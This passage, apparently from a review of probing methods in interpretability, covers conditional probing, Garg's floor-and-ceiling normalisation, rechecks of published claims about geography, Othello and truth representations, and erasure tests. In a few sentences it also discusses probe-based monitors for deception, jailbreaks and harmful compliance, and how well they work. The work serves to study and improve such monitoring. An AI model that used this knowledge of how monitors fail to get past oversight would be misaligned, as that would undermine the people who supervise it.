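RoBERTa's part-of-speech gain falls by a fifth by the last layer when measured by separate scores, but its conditional gain falls by only 4%. The later layers evidently lose information about the word's identity but keep what the context revealed about its part of speech. The gain for sentiment falls steeply by either method, so sentiment does become harder to extract.

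The method is also relevant to the dispute over ELMo's two layers, where probes had higher accuracy on the first layer and higher selectivity on the second. The first layer leads on part of speech by 0.04 bits with separate scores, but by only 0.02 bits with conditional probing. Word identity therefore explains some of the lead, as Hewitt and Liang suspected, but the first layer is still slightly ahead.

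These numbers are estimates from trained probes and have some error. For sentiment in ELMo's first layer, the conditional gain (0.17 bits) is smaller than the difference between the separate scores (0.18 bits), which would be impossible with perfect probes.

### Classifiers that see only the text

For labels that describe a whole text, experimenters often use a baseline that has no access to the model. The usual choice, TF-IDF, represents a text by how often each word occurs in it, with less weight on words that are common across texts. A simple classifier then predicts the label from these numbers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both this classifier and a constant guess of the most common label.

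How much a probe finds beyond what the input gives away varies widely by property. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reports 90% accuracy for probes that sort questions by the kind of thinking they demand. That is far above chance (16.7%), but only 17 points more than TF-IDF, a measure based on word frequencies, which gets 73%. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that word patterns are nearly enough to detect toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training). They work less well for sentiment, where a phrase like "not bad" can be praise. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probes for high-stakes conversations clearly beat word statistics.

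A probe can also do worse than a classifier that uses only the text. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), TF-IDF predicted the strength of the evidence behind medical claims better than probes on the models' activations. Adding the activations to TF-IDF helped in none of 22 models and lowered the score by 5.6 points. An ideal classifier would have avoided this drop by ignoring the activations, so the combined classifier used its inputs poorly, and its failure alone doesn't show that the activations contain nothing extra. In a more convincing test, which removed what the words predicted, the probe's output had a correlation of only 0.114 with the true strength, and the correlation was not significant in any model.

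Researchers can also choose test inputs that a text classifier is likely to get wrong. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed for the capabilities that a user's request calls for, and included 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were right on 79% of these, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on short word sequences or sentence embeddings.

For deception, some researchers use a stronger baseline, a monitor that reads the whole transcript. They judge a probe by how much its scores improve that monitor, which is effectively conditional probing, though they don't call it that. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that access to activations helps less than hoped wherever the transcript is already enough to determine the answer.

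### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain over a baseline is still hard to judge without knowing how large it could have been. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) therefore places each probe score between two reference points. T is the quantity to predict, O is a simple part of the input that the experimenter chooses, and I is the full input.

floor = 1 − (average variance of T given O) / (variance of T)

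ceiling = 1 − (average variance of T given I) / (variance of T)

The floor is the best R² that anyone could reach from the simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best from the full input. The activations are a function of the full input, so no probe can beat the ceiling. A probe can score below the floor, however, if the network has discarded some of the simple inputs. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

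share = (R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg's results for scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, show why this matters. The target was a measure of how precisely a gene's activity can be estimated from the data, and the simple input was how thoroughly each cell had been sequenced. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, but the floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and the shares were nearly equal, at 57% and 52%.

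Headroom can vanish in two ways. Let Z be a hidden variable that the network has to infer, and X the part of the input that isn't in O. The target may hardly depend on Z, in which case the floor rises to the ceiling. Or X may reveal hardly anything about Z, in which case the ceiling falls to the floor. Garg proves a bound for each case. If T changes by at most L per unit of Z, then

headroom ≤ L² × (average variance of Z given O) / (variance of T)

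If changes in Z can move T by at most M in total, then

headroom ≤ M² × I(X; Z | O) / (2 × variance of T)

where I(X; Z | O) is the mutual information between X and Z for someone who already knows O, in nats.

Two fair bits, b₁ and b₂, are enough to show both the floor and the headroom. Let T = b₁ + c × b₂. The simple input is b₁, and the extra evidence is a copy of b₂ that is wrong with probability q. The floor is then 1/(1 + c²), and the headroom is c²(1 − 2q)²/(1 + c²).

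| Case | Floor | Ceiling | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₂ matters and the copy is perfect (c = 1, q = 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| b₂ hardly matters (c = 0.1, q = 0) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| The copy is poor (c = 1, q = 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

In the second case, a probe may have found nothing about b₂ despite an R² of 0.99, while a probe in the third case has found everything there was to find with an R² of 0.52.

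### When the data change

Garg tested the method on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines many studies of the same effect into one estimate. Study i reports an estimate xᵢ and its sampling variance σᵢ². The true effect also varies between studies, with a variance τ² that is not included in the network's input. The best weight for each study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). For example, if two studies have sampling variances of 0.1 and 1, the first should get 91% of the weight if τ² is 0, but only 71% if τ² is 0.5. To weight the studies well, the network has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter.

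The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of all the weights. The simple inputs were the sampling variances, and the full input added the estimates. Because Garg simulated the data, the exact floor and ceiling were known. After training, Garg changed the data so that sampling noise, and no longer the variation between studies, caused most of the scatter. These are the results for the largest network:

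| | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share recovered | 78% | 82% |

The share recovered stayed the same on the changed data, within the variation between training runs. The drop in the raw score alone would suggest that the network represents the weights much less well, but the ceiling fell even more because noisier studies provide less information about τ².

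Conditional probing would have been misleading here. With the sampling variances as the baseline, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31. But the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the gain was about 95% of the headroom both times. Both quantities were estimated with linear readers.

A linear probe on the activations predicted τ² itself with an R² of 0.64 on the original data. A linear probe on the raw inputs could not do this. The sampling variances are independent of τ², and no weighted sum of the estimates can track it, because reversing the sign of every estimate reverses the sum but leaves the scatter unchanged. The network must therefore have done the nonlinear part of the computation.

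### Four published claims, rechecked

Garg then revisited four well-known claims about what language models represent. For each claim, Garg trained several kinds of linear and nonlinear readers on a simple description of the input, used the best one's score as the floor, and set the ceiling at 1. Scores are R² for places and accuracy for the rest.

| Test | Floor | Probe | Share recovered | Did the claim hold? |
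|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% | Yes |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% | Yes |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% | No |
| Othello, black or white disc, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% | No |
| Othello, own or opponent's disc, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% | Yes |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% | Yes |
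| Age of the user | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11% | Not shown |

**Geography.** Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 models the names of places and used linear probes to predict their coordinates. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. Garg's floor predicted the coordinates from only the spelling of the name, in sequences of two to four characters. Spelling predicts location fairly well, partly because some names include a state, but the probes did much better on the world and United States datasets.

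The models' scores did not exceed the floor for New York City. The largest model's 0.36 lies inside the floor's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the smallest model's 0.22 lies below it. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of single cities, but the New York City scores could equally come from borough names and numbers in the text.

Even if a probe predicts locations better than the spelling of place names does, the model may not contain a map of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that a model might store only which country a place is in, and the probe could then learn each country's coordinates from its training labels. They tested this by leaving one whole country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to the target's true location than the target's own predicted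 location was, which is 0.5 for random guesses. For the largest model, leaving countries out raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence for a real map.

A higher floor weakens the case further. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) uses vectors for Wikipedia articles, fitted to the links between articles and the words around those links, so no network processes the name. On the places that have such a vector, the vectors reached an R² of 0.79 for both latitude and longitude, against 0.89 and 0.90 for the smallest Llama-2 model. Llama-2 therefore closes about half of the gap between this floor and a perfect score of 1, compared with 70% of the gap above the spelling floor. For the year in which historical figures died, the vectors scored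 0.80 and Llama-2 scored 0.82, so the share drops from 46% above the spelling floor to about 10% above this one.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation for why a linear probe can decode coordinates from the vectors of place names. How often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places, and this pattern alone produces such vectors.

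Most of the score also comes from information about the country. Barenholtz found that giving every place its country's average coordinates yields an R² of 0.96 or more. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that the country could predict, the probe's R² fell to 0.01 or less. Within countries, a new probe's predictions still had a correlation of about 0.5 with the true coordinates. The evidence thus supports the view that the activations contain geographical information well beyond spelling, but only rough information about where places are within each country.

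In the board game Othello, a new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps, so the board depends on the whole history of moves. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves and reported in 2022 that its activations represent the board. Garg's floor predicted the board from who had placed a disc on each square and when, without simulating any flips. For the labels black, white and empty, a linear probe on the activations did worse than this floor. Conditional probing also found no gain, since adding the activations to the placement data lowered accuracy by 0.001.

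In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed encoding discs as the player's own or the opponent's. A linear probe for this encoding recovered 92% of the headroom, with a conditional gain of 0.18, so the claim holds for this encoding. A nonlinear probe for black and white recovered 45%, but this is weaker evidence because the probe might work out some flips itself. Whether linear or nonlinear probes are the right test here is disputed.

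Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that a single direction in the activations separates true statements from false ones. Garg's floor predicted whether each statement was true from its words and letter sequences. It was right 97% and 99% of the time on two datasets that compare numbers, so a high probe score on those datasets is little evidence that the probe found more than the input gives away. On most of the other datasets, the floor was near chance.

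Transfer between datasets is a better test, because a cue in the wording of one dataset rarely works in another. Probes trained on number comparisons classified Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while the floor stayed at chance. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations did about as well on negated translations.

The claim did not hold for every transfer. In the transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" statements, the floor's accuracy was 0%, because a cue that marks true statements in the first set marks false ones in the second. The probe for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 7% and seems to have learned much the same cue. The probe for the largest model scored 55%, near chance. Garg gives no share for this transfer because the formula is meaningless when the floor is far below chance.

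**User demographics.** Yida Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes on a Llama-2 chat model could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that saw only the conversation's words got 92% to 98%, and it did about as well from the user's messages alone. Language models had written these conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text made the attribute obvious. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by one model and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, which suggests that the classifier relied partly on the writing model's style. The chat model may still represent these attributes, but the probes' scores can't establish that it does.

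### Choosing the floor and estimating the ceiling

The share depends on the choice of floor, as the geography results show. In Othello, the nonlinear probe recovered 72% of the headroom when the floor used only the square's position and the move number, but 45% when the floor also included who had placed each disc. The choice mattered less for a model that Garg fine-tuned on molecules, where the share for one orbital energy stayed between 69% and 71% across four increasingly rich floors. Garg advises experimenters to choose the floor before looking at the probe scores, and to report several if none is clearly right.

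A badly chosen floor can also make the probe's computation look like the network's. Suppose the simple input for the exclusive-or is b₁ alone. The floor is then 0 and the ceiling 1, and an MLP probe on Network A recovers all the headroom, even though that network only copied its input. If the simple input is both bits and the reader is an MLP, the floor is 1 and there is no headroom to recover. A score above the floor shows that the network contributed something only if the floor's reader is as capable as the probe and receives everything the probe could get from a plain copy of the input.

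A floor or ceiling that is too low inflates the share. In the meta-analysis experiment, the exact ceiling for the original data was 0.82, but linear readers estimated it at 0.63. With linear readers, the network appeared to recover 95% of the headroom instead of 78%. For the four published claims, Garg avoided a low ceiling by setting it at 1, which can only make a positive share smaller. The floors could still be too low, because a better reader of the text might have scored higher.

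Even an exact share doesn't show that the network uses the information. On the original data, the error of Garg's largest network was within 3% of the error of an ideal estimator that knew τ². On the changed data, it was about twice the ideal estimator's. Some of that gap is unavoidable because the network has to infer τ² from noisy studies, but Garg didn't calculate how much. The rest would arise because the network has the information but weights the studies badly. The share stayed near 80% throughout, so we can't use it to distinguish between the two explanations.

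## How powerful should the probe be?

Selectivity, V-information and the gain over a floor all depend on which probes the experimenter allows. A weak probe may miss something the network has computed, and a strong one may compute it itself. Both problems arose when researchers probed the Othello network.

### What the Othello probes computed

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this network to continue lists of moves without ever showing it a board or the rules. After it had trained on 20 million random games, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

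Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. An MLP with one hidden layer cut the error to 1.7%. The same kind of MLP still got 25.4% wrong on the untrained network, so the low error didn't come simply from the probe computing the board from whatever information about the moves remains in a random network. They concluded that the trained network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

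In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda suspected that such a powerful probe could mislead. Nanda found a neuron that responded to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. The network plays both sides, and the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe trained only on odd moves, or only on even ones, was nearly perfect.

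Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. These are the lowest errors at any layer, in per cent:

| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear; black, white, empty | 20.4 | 25.0 |
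| MLP; black, white, empty | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Linear; mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4 |

For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move, and let w be 1 if that player is white. The disc is black exactly when m and w differ, so its colour is the exclusive-or of two bits. With the original labels, the linear probe had the same problem as on Network A, which stores two bits but not their exclusive-or. If half the squares are empty, a probe that identifies every empty square and guesses the colour of each disc gets 25% of squares wrong, which matches the later measurement. Nanda speculates that the MLP extracted the two bits and combined them.

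If so, the MLP computed only the last step, and the network had already done the harder part of working out which discs each move flips. A linear probe with the original labels failed to detect the result of that work, while the MLP detected it but gave the wrong impression of how the network stores it.

Even with the new labels, not all of the probe's score is evidence of hard computation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe trained on these labels also succeeds on a single-layer network, and Garg's baseline got most squares right without simulating any flips.

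Whether a representation counts as linear also depends on what we say it represents. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and stores the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

### Why linear probes are the usual choice

One argument for a linear probe is that it can do little computing of its own, and another is that networks themselves read activations linearly. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) traces the second argument to Alain and Bengio, who reasoned that a network's job is to make the answer linearly separable for its final layer.

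*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) extends the argument to the inside of transformers, where attention also moves information between words by weighted sums. If a component calculates the weighted sum w · h of the activations h, any part of h perpendicular to w has no effect on the sum. So whatever fact the component picks up must lie along the direction w in every sentence.

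This covers only facts that a linear component picks up. The MLP layers of a transformer also compute weighted sums, but then apply a nonlinear function to them, so they can compute the exclusive-or of two bits. A linear probe can therefore miss information that an MLP uses. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of its linear final layer. The network answered about 95% of the problems correctly, but a linear probe on the MLP's input got only about 20%. In some training runs the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and then the linear probe succeeded too.

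In ordinary language models, the choice between linear and MLP probes often matters less. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, tried MLPs first, reached the same conclusions with linear probes and kept the linear ones. But a small dataset can hide an MLP's advantage. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) looked for signs of misconceptions in language models. On a task with 565 examples, MLPs scored lower than linear probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. On a second task with 15,384 examples, they scored higher in all 12, though by at most 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.

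A larger probe can also extract less than a smaller one from the same input. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probed the text side of an image-and-text model for spatial relations. In the early layers, an MLP scored higher than a linear probe, but its best score there (0.214) was about the same as the MLP's score on a plain list of the words in the text (0.218). Logistic regression scored 0.359 on that list. An experimenter who had probed only the activations might have credited the network with the MLP's gain over the linear probe.

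### What strong probes find, and what they rebuild

Supporters of strong probes worry about missing information that a network stores nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which nonlinear probes recovered structure that linear ones had missed. Nadaf trained an MLP to predict the first letter of a word, and it scored 0.91, while two linear methods that translate activations into words scored 0.08. However, those two methods were not trained to find the letter, and a linear probe trained to do so might have succeeded.

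*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) gives a clear example of a probe computing information instead of reading it out. Steier asked how much a network's activations reveal about a molecule's geometry beyond what its composition (which elements it contains and in what proportions) reveals. Steier fitted a linear regression to predict the activations from the composition and kept only the residuals, the part of the activations that the regression could not predict.

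As a check, Steier tried to use the residuals to predict the average mass of a molecule's atoms, which depends only on composition. Ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, had an R² of about −0.003 on all six networks in the comparison. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, had an R² of 0.68 to 0.95.

The trees succeeded because linear regression removes only the part of the activations that is linearly related to composition. Suppose molecules contain 0, 1 or 3 oxygen atoms, equally often, and one activation stores the square of that number, which is 0, 1 or 9. The best-fitting straight line leaves residuals of 0.86, −1.29 and 0.43. The residuals are uncorrelated with the number of atoms, so a linear probe recovers nothing. But all three residuals are different, so a tree can recover the number exactly by checking which range a residual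 falls into.

Average mass is a weighted sum of the proportions of the elements, and the regression had removed everything a linear probe could use to predict it. Ridge regression was therefore bound to score about zero, so its result doesn't show that linear probes are reliable in general. The experiment does show that a tree's score on geometry could come from composition. But as a test of whether composition had been erased, the trees correctly showed that it had not.

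Steier also tested for geometry without relying on a weak probe, by comparing molecules with the same formula, which composition can't tell apart. Given the best network's residuals for two such molecules, a classifier picked the one with the larger value of an electronic property 94.6% of the time.

### Linear probes can compute too

A linear probe on a random layer is in effect an MLP with an untrained hidden layer. A random unit has a 50% chance of making the exclusive-or of two bits linearly readable, so the chance that at least one of ten units does is 99.9%.

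Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, draw on a general theorem about this effect. Each random nonlinear unit computes a different function of the input, and weighted sums of enough such functions can approximate any sufficiently smooth target. In their simulation, two hidden numbers determined the input to a small network. When the network had random weights and was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers with an R² near 1, as well as it did from a trained network.

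They therefore also run the prediction backwards, from the answer to the activations:

reverse R² = 1 − (squared error when predicting the activations linearly from the answer) / (variance of the activations)

At a width of 1,024, the reverse R² was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.78 for a trained one. It rose to 0.99 when training included a penalty on large weights. Pretrained image networks fell between a random network and one whose activations are mostly a linear copy of the probed properties.

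For example, in Network B the exclusive-or predicts the third number perfectly and the two bits not at all, so the reverse R² is 1/3. If the lucky random unit replaces the third number, a linear probe still succeeds, but the reverse R² falls to 1/11. A low value doesn't prove that a network didn't compute the answer, though, because a network can store a useful fact in a direction that contributes little to the variance.

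Such accidental answers also occur in trained language models. In 2024, Samuel Marks observed that linear probes can often read the exclusive-or of two features from a model's activations, as *Compressed Computation* (2025) recounts. The combinations in his experiments had no obvious use. One example combined whether a statement begins with "Alice:" with whether it contains "not". Shuffling the model's weights removed the effect, so the number of activations alone can't explain it.

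A comment on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggests interference between features as the cause. Suppose the network adds a vector v to its activations when feature a is present, but v + d when feature b is present too. The activations then contain d exactly when both features are present, and a linear probe can calculate

exclusive-or = a + b − 2 × (both present)

The probe needs a larger weight to detect a smaller d. In the toy network of *Compressed Computation*, the largest weight for reading a single feature was 4, and the largest for the exclusive-or was about 13. A penalty on large weights therefore makes a linear probe less likely to rely on such leftovers.

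### A probe built like part of the network

Pimentel and colleagues propose giving a probe the same form as the network component whose access to information is in question. They call this the architectural bottleneck principle. The probe should be linear if that component is a linear final layer, and an MLP of the same size if it is an MLP.

They applied the principle to attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that compare words at different positions. For words i and j with activations rᵢ and rⱼ, a head calculates the score

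αᵢⱼ = (K rᵢ) · (Q rⱼ)

where K and Q are tables of weights, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The probe uses the same formula with new tables K and Q, and learns to give a large weight to each link in the sentence's dependency tree. The probability of a whole tree is the product of the weights of its links, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees.

The measure is V-information, where V is the set of functions that a head of this form can compute. English sentences contained an estimated 31.2 bits about their trees. The probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT (90%), 27.7 from ALBERT, a smaller relative (89%), and 25.5 from RoBERTa (82%). It could not extract most of the information from an untrained network. A simpler probe with K equal to Q, similar to those in earlier work, extracted 23 bits at best, so researchers who used such probes probably underestimated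 what attention heads can use.

But when Pimentel and colleagues put the attention weights of BERT's own heads into the same formula, no head's weights closely resembled syntax trees. The information might be divided among several heads, or the heads might not use it. The probe can use any K and Q, while a real head has only the ones it learned in training. So a successful probe shows what an attention head could extract if someone trained it to.

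A probe that copies a component of the network can also still compute. If the next component after Network A is an MLP, the principle permits an MLP probe, which calculates the exclusive-or itself. The result then shows that the network is at most one step away from the answer, which is still worth knowing.

### Reporting the whole trade-off

Another proposal from 2020, called Pareto probing, removes the need to choose a single probe. The experimenter trains probes of many sizes and reports the best accuracy at each level of complexity. For the exclusive-or on Network A, the best accuracy is 50% for a probe that ignores the activations, 75% for a linear probe, still 75% for an MLP with one hidden unit, and 100% for an MLP with two. On Network B, the linear probe reaches 100%, so the two networks have different curves even though both curves end at 100%.

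The Othello results form two such curves. With colours as labels, accuracy jumps when the probe gains a hidden layer, but with "mine" and "yours" as labels, a linear probe is already near the highest accuracy. The curve therefore depends on the labels as well as the network, and on whether the experimenter measures complexity by hidden units, parameters or the ability to fit random labels. No point on the curve marks where the probe stops reading out information and starts computing it.

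### Deriving the probe from symmetry

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* tries to derive the permitted probes from a general principle. Take two networks that give the same output scores for every input x, each by taking weighted sums of its last activations:

Λ₁ h₁(x) = Λ₂ h₂(x)

If neither network has redundant activations in that layer, a linear map can recover the activations from the scores, so one network's activations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. If the final layer also adds constants, the transformation can include a shift, which makes it affine. Because the networks behave identically, neither set of coordinates is more correct, so a family of probes should be able to make the same predictions from either network's activations. Otherwise a fact could count as accessible in one network and inaccessible in the other.

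This requirement alone would permit extremely powerful families, so the paper also requires simplicity. Sums and multiples of permitted functions must also be permitted, and a finite number of functions must generate all the others. Apart from the trivial family containing just zero, the only families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree.

Functions of a single activation x show why. If the family contains ReLU(x), it must also contain ReLU(x − t) for every shift t, and no finite set of functions can generate them all. Shifting e^x only multiplies it by a constant, but rescaling x gives e^(2x), e^(3x) and so on, which no finite set can generate either. Shifting or rescaling x² always gives a combination of x², x and 1, so those three functions are enough.

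A linear probe is a polynomial of degree 1. A quadratic probe, of degree 2, can also use products of two activations, so it can compute the exclusive-or of two bits, b₁ + b₂ − 2b₁b₂. In an experiment with two bits hidden among 64 activations, the linear probe predicted their exclusive-or correctly 50.1% of the time and the quadratic probe 100%.

They also tested whether probes could detect if a subject and a verb agree in number, using three small language models. Linear probes first produced 30 scores for each word, and a second probe combined the scores. A linear second probe ranked an agreeing pair above a non-agreeing one 73% to 76% of the time. A quadratic one restricted to a single product did so 90% to 96% of the time, a gain of 16.8 to 20.0 points. However, the subjects and verbs came from different sentences that the model had never processed together, so the model could not have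 compared them and the quadratic probe must have made the comparison itself.

The derivation also has limits. The symmetry is exact only for the final layer, and the paper leaves open what replaces it deeper in the network. The result also depends heavily on requiring the probe family to be closed under addition. MLPs with a fixed number of hidden units meet the symmetry requirement, since they can adapt to any affine change of coordinates by changing their first weights, but the theorem excludes them because adding two such MLPs generally takes more hidden units. The single-product probes that did best in the agreement test aren't closed under addition either, though they belong to the larger quadratic family. Finally, the theorem doesn't determine which degree to use.

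### Which probe suits which question

The five positions conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions:

| Question | Suitable probe |
|---|---|
| Do the activations still reveal a fact that someone tried to remove? | The strongest that can be trained |
| Could a given component of the network extract the fact? | One with the same form as the component |
| Is the fact stored as a direction in the activations? | Linear, with an untrained network for comparison |
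| How hard is the fact to extract? | A range of probes, with the whole curve reported |
| Do conclusions about the last layer depend on its coordinates? | Polynomial, of a stated degree |

In *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026) chose their probe to suit their question. They asked whether image networks represent the physical state of tropical cyclones up to a linear change of coordinates, so they used a linear probe. They explicitly allow that a nonlinear one might recover more. Their negative result for intense storms is therefore about how the networks organise the information, and doesn't show that the information is missing.

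For a safety monitor, it may not matter whether the probe or the network does the computing. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* describes a monitor that should raise an alarm when a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. This is an exclusive-or of whether the request is harmful and whether the model refuses it. A quadratic probe ranked a case that deserved an alarm above one that didn't 97% of the time, compared with 91% for a linear probe. If the monitor also works on new kinds of requests, it is no objection that it combines the two signals itself.

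Limiting the probe's power isn't enough to establish whether the network or the probe computed the answer, since even a linear probe can finish a computation. The experimenter also has to try the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did.

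## Does the network use what the probe finds?

The later layers of a network learn their task without any probe, so if their output depends on a variable in the activations, that variable was there before anyone trained a probe to find it. Evidence that the network uses a variable is therefore evidence that the network, not the probe, computed it.

### Facts the network has no use for

A network can encode information that doesn't help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. An MLP probe then predicted the tense of new sentences from the network's activations.

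For the simplest network, which adds up word vectors, the probe was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the same network was trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, the probe scored 82.4%. Ravichander and colleagues repeated this with two other properties, whether the subject was singular or plural and whether the object was, and with three more networks. Making a property useless never lowered the probe's score by more than three points.

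Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. With random starting vectors and the full training data, the simplest network's score on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. But networks can also pick up irrelevant information on their own. In a synthetic task, the network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. The experimenters inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information.

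A fact can also become decodable before the network can use it. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained six small transformers on eight tasks, such as reversing digits and adding numbers, and saved many copies of each network during training. For each copy, Billa used a linear probe on the last layer to predict the next character of the correct answer. Shortly before the smallest network learned to reverse five digits, it got 2% of the answers right, while the probe got 83% of the characters right. The network's own output step is also linear, apart from a rescaling, so it could have used the same information with different weights.

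The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the network has to get the whole answer right and the probe only one character at a time. If the probe's errors are independent, 83% accuracy per character means it would get about 39% of five-digit answers completely right, still far more than the network's 2%. On two-digit addition, however, the smallest network scored 43% and the probe 75%. The same conversion gives the probe 56% for two-digit answers and 42% for three-digit ones, so little of the gap remains.

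On the parity task, the network spells out "ODD" or "EVEN", so the first letter determines the rest. A probe that guessed the first letter and spelled the rest correctly would get about 86% of the letters right, and the probe on the smallest network got 87%. Billa also warns that some probes score highly even on random weights. The digit-reversal result is therefore better evidence that the network has an answer it can't yet produce.

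### Erasing a property

In *amnesic probing*, the experimenter removes a property from the activations and checks whether the network gets worse at its own task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove it with a series of linear probes:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations h.
2. Remove the part of h that the probe uses. For a probe with a single weight vector w, the new activations are h − (w · h / w · w) w, and their weighted sum with w is zero.
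3. Train a new probe on the new activations and remove what it uses. Repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the remaining activations to the rest of the network and measure its performance.

Erasure can show whether a network uses a value it stores. Suppose Network B, which stores two bits and their exclusive-or, has to output the exclusive-or. One version copies the stored value to the output, and another ignores it and recomputes the answer from the two bits. Both versions are always right, and a linear probe is perfectly accurate on both. Erasure sets the stored exclusive-or to zero and then stops, because a linear probe can't learn the exclusive-or from the two bits. After erasure, the version that copies the stored value always outputs 0 and is right half the time, while the version that recomputes the answer is still always right.

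Elazar and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts words. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, it was correct 94% of the time before any erasure.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
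| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The probe easily found where phrases start, but erasing this information did not harm BERT's performance. BERT may have used the information in earlier layers and no longer needed it. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from erasure, though six is a small sample for such a test.

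The last column is a control. Removing any directions may make the network less accurate, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random ones. Erasing parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by only about 4. Accuracy fell most on words with a grammatical role. In a version where BERT predicted a hidden word from its context, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "a" to "final".

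The evidence for dependency labels is weaker. Erasing them meant removing 738 directions from BERT's vectors, which have only 768 dimensions, so removing the same number of random directions also destroyed most of BERT's ability to predict words. When the word was hidden, accuracy was 4.7% in both cases. By the paper's own rule, this is no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels, although the paper lists them among the properties that matter for word prediction.

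A second control checks whether erasure also removed other information. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct part-of-speech tags back to BERT as extra inputs and retrained its output step. Accuracy rose to 97%, so the missing tags can account for the earlier drop in accuracy.

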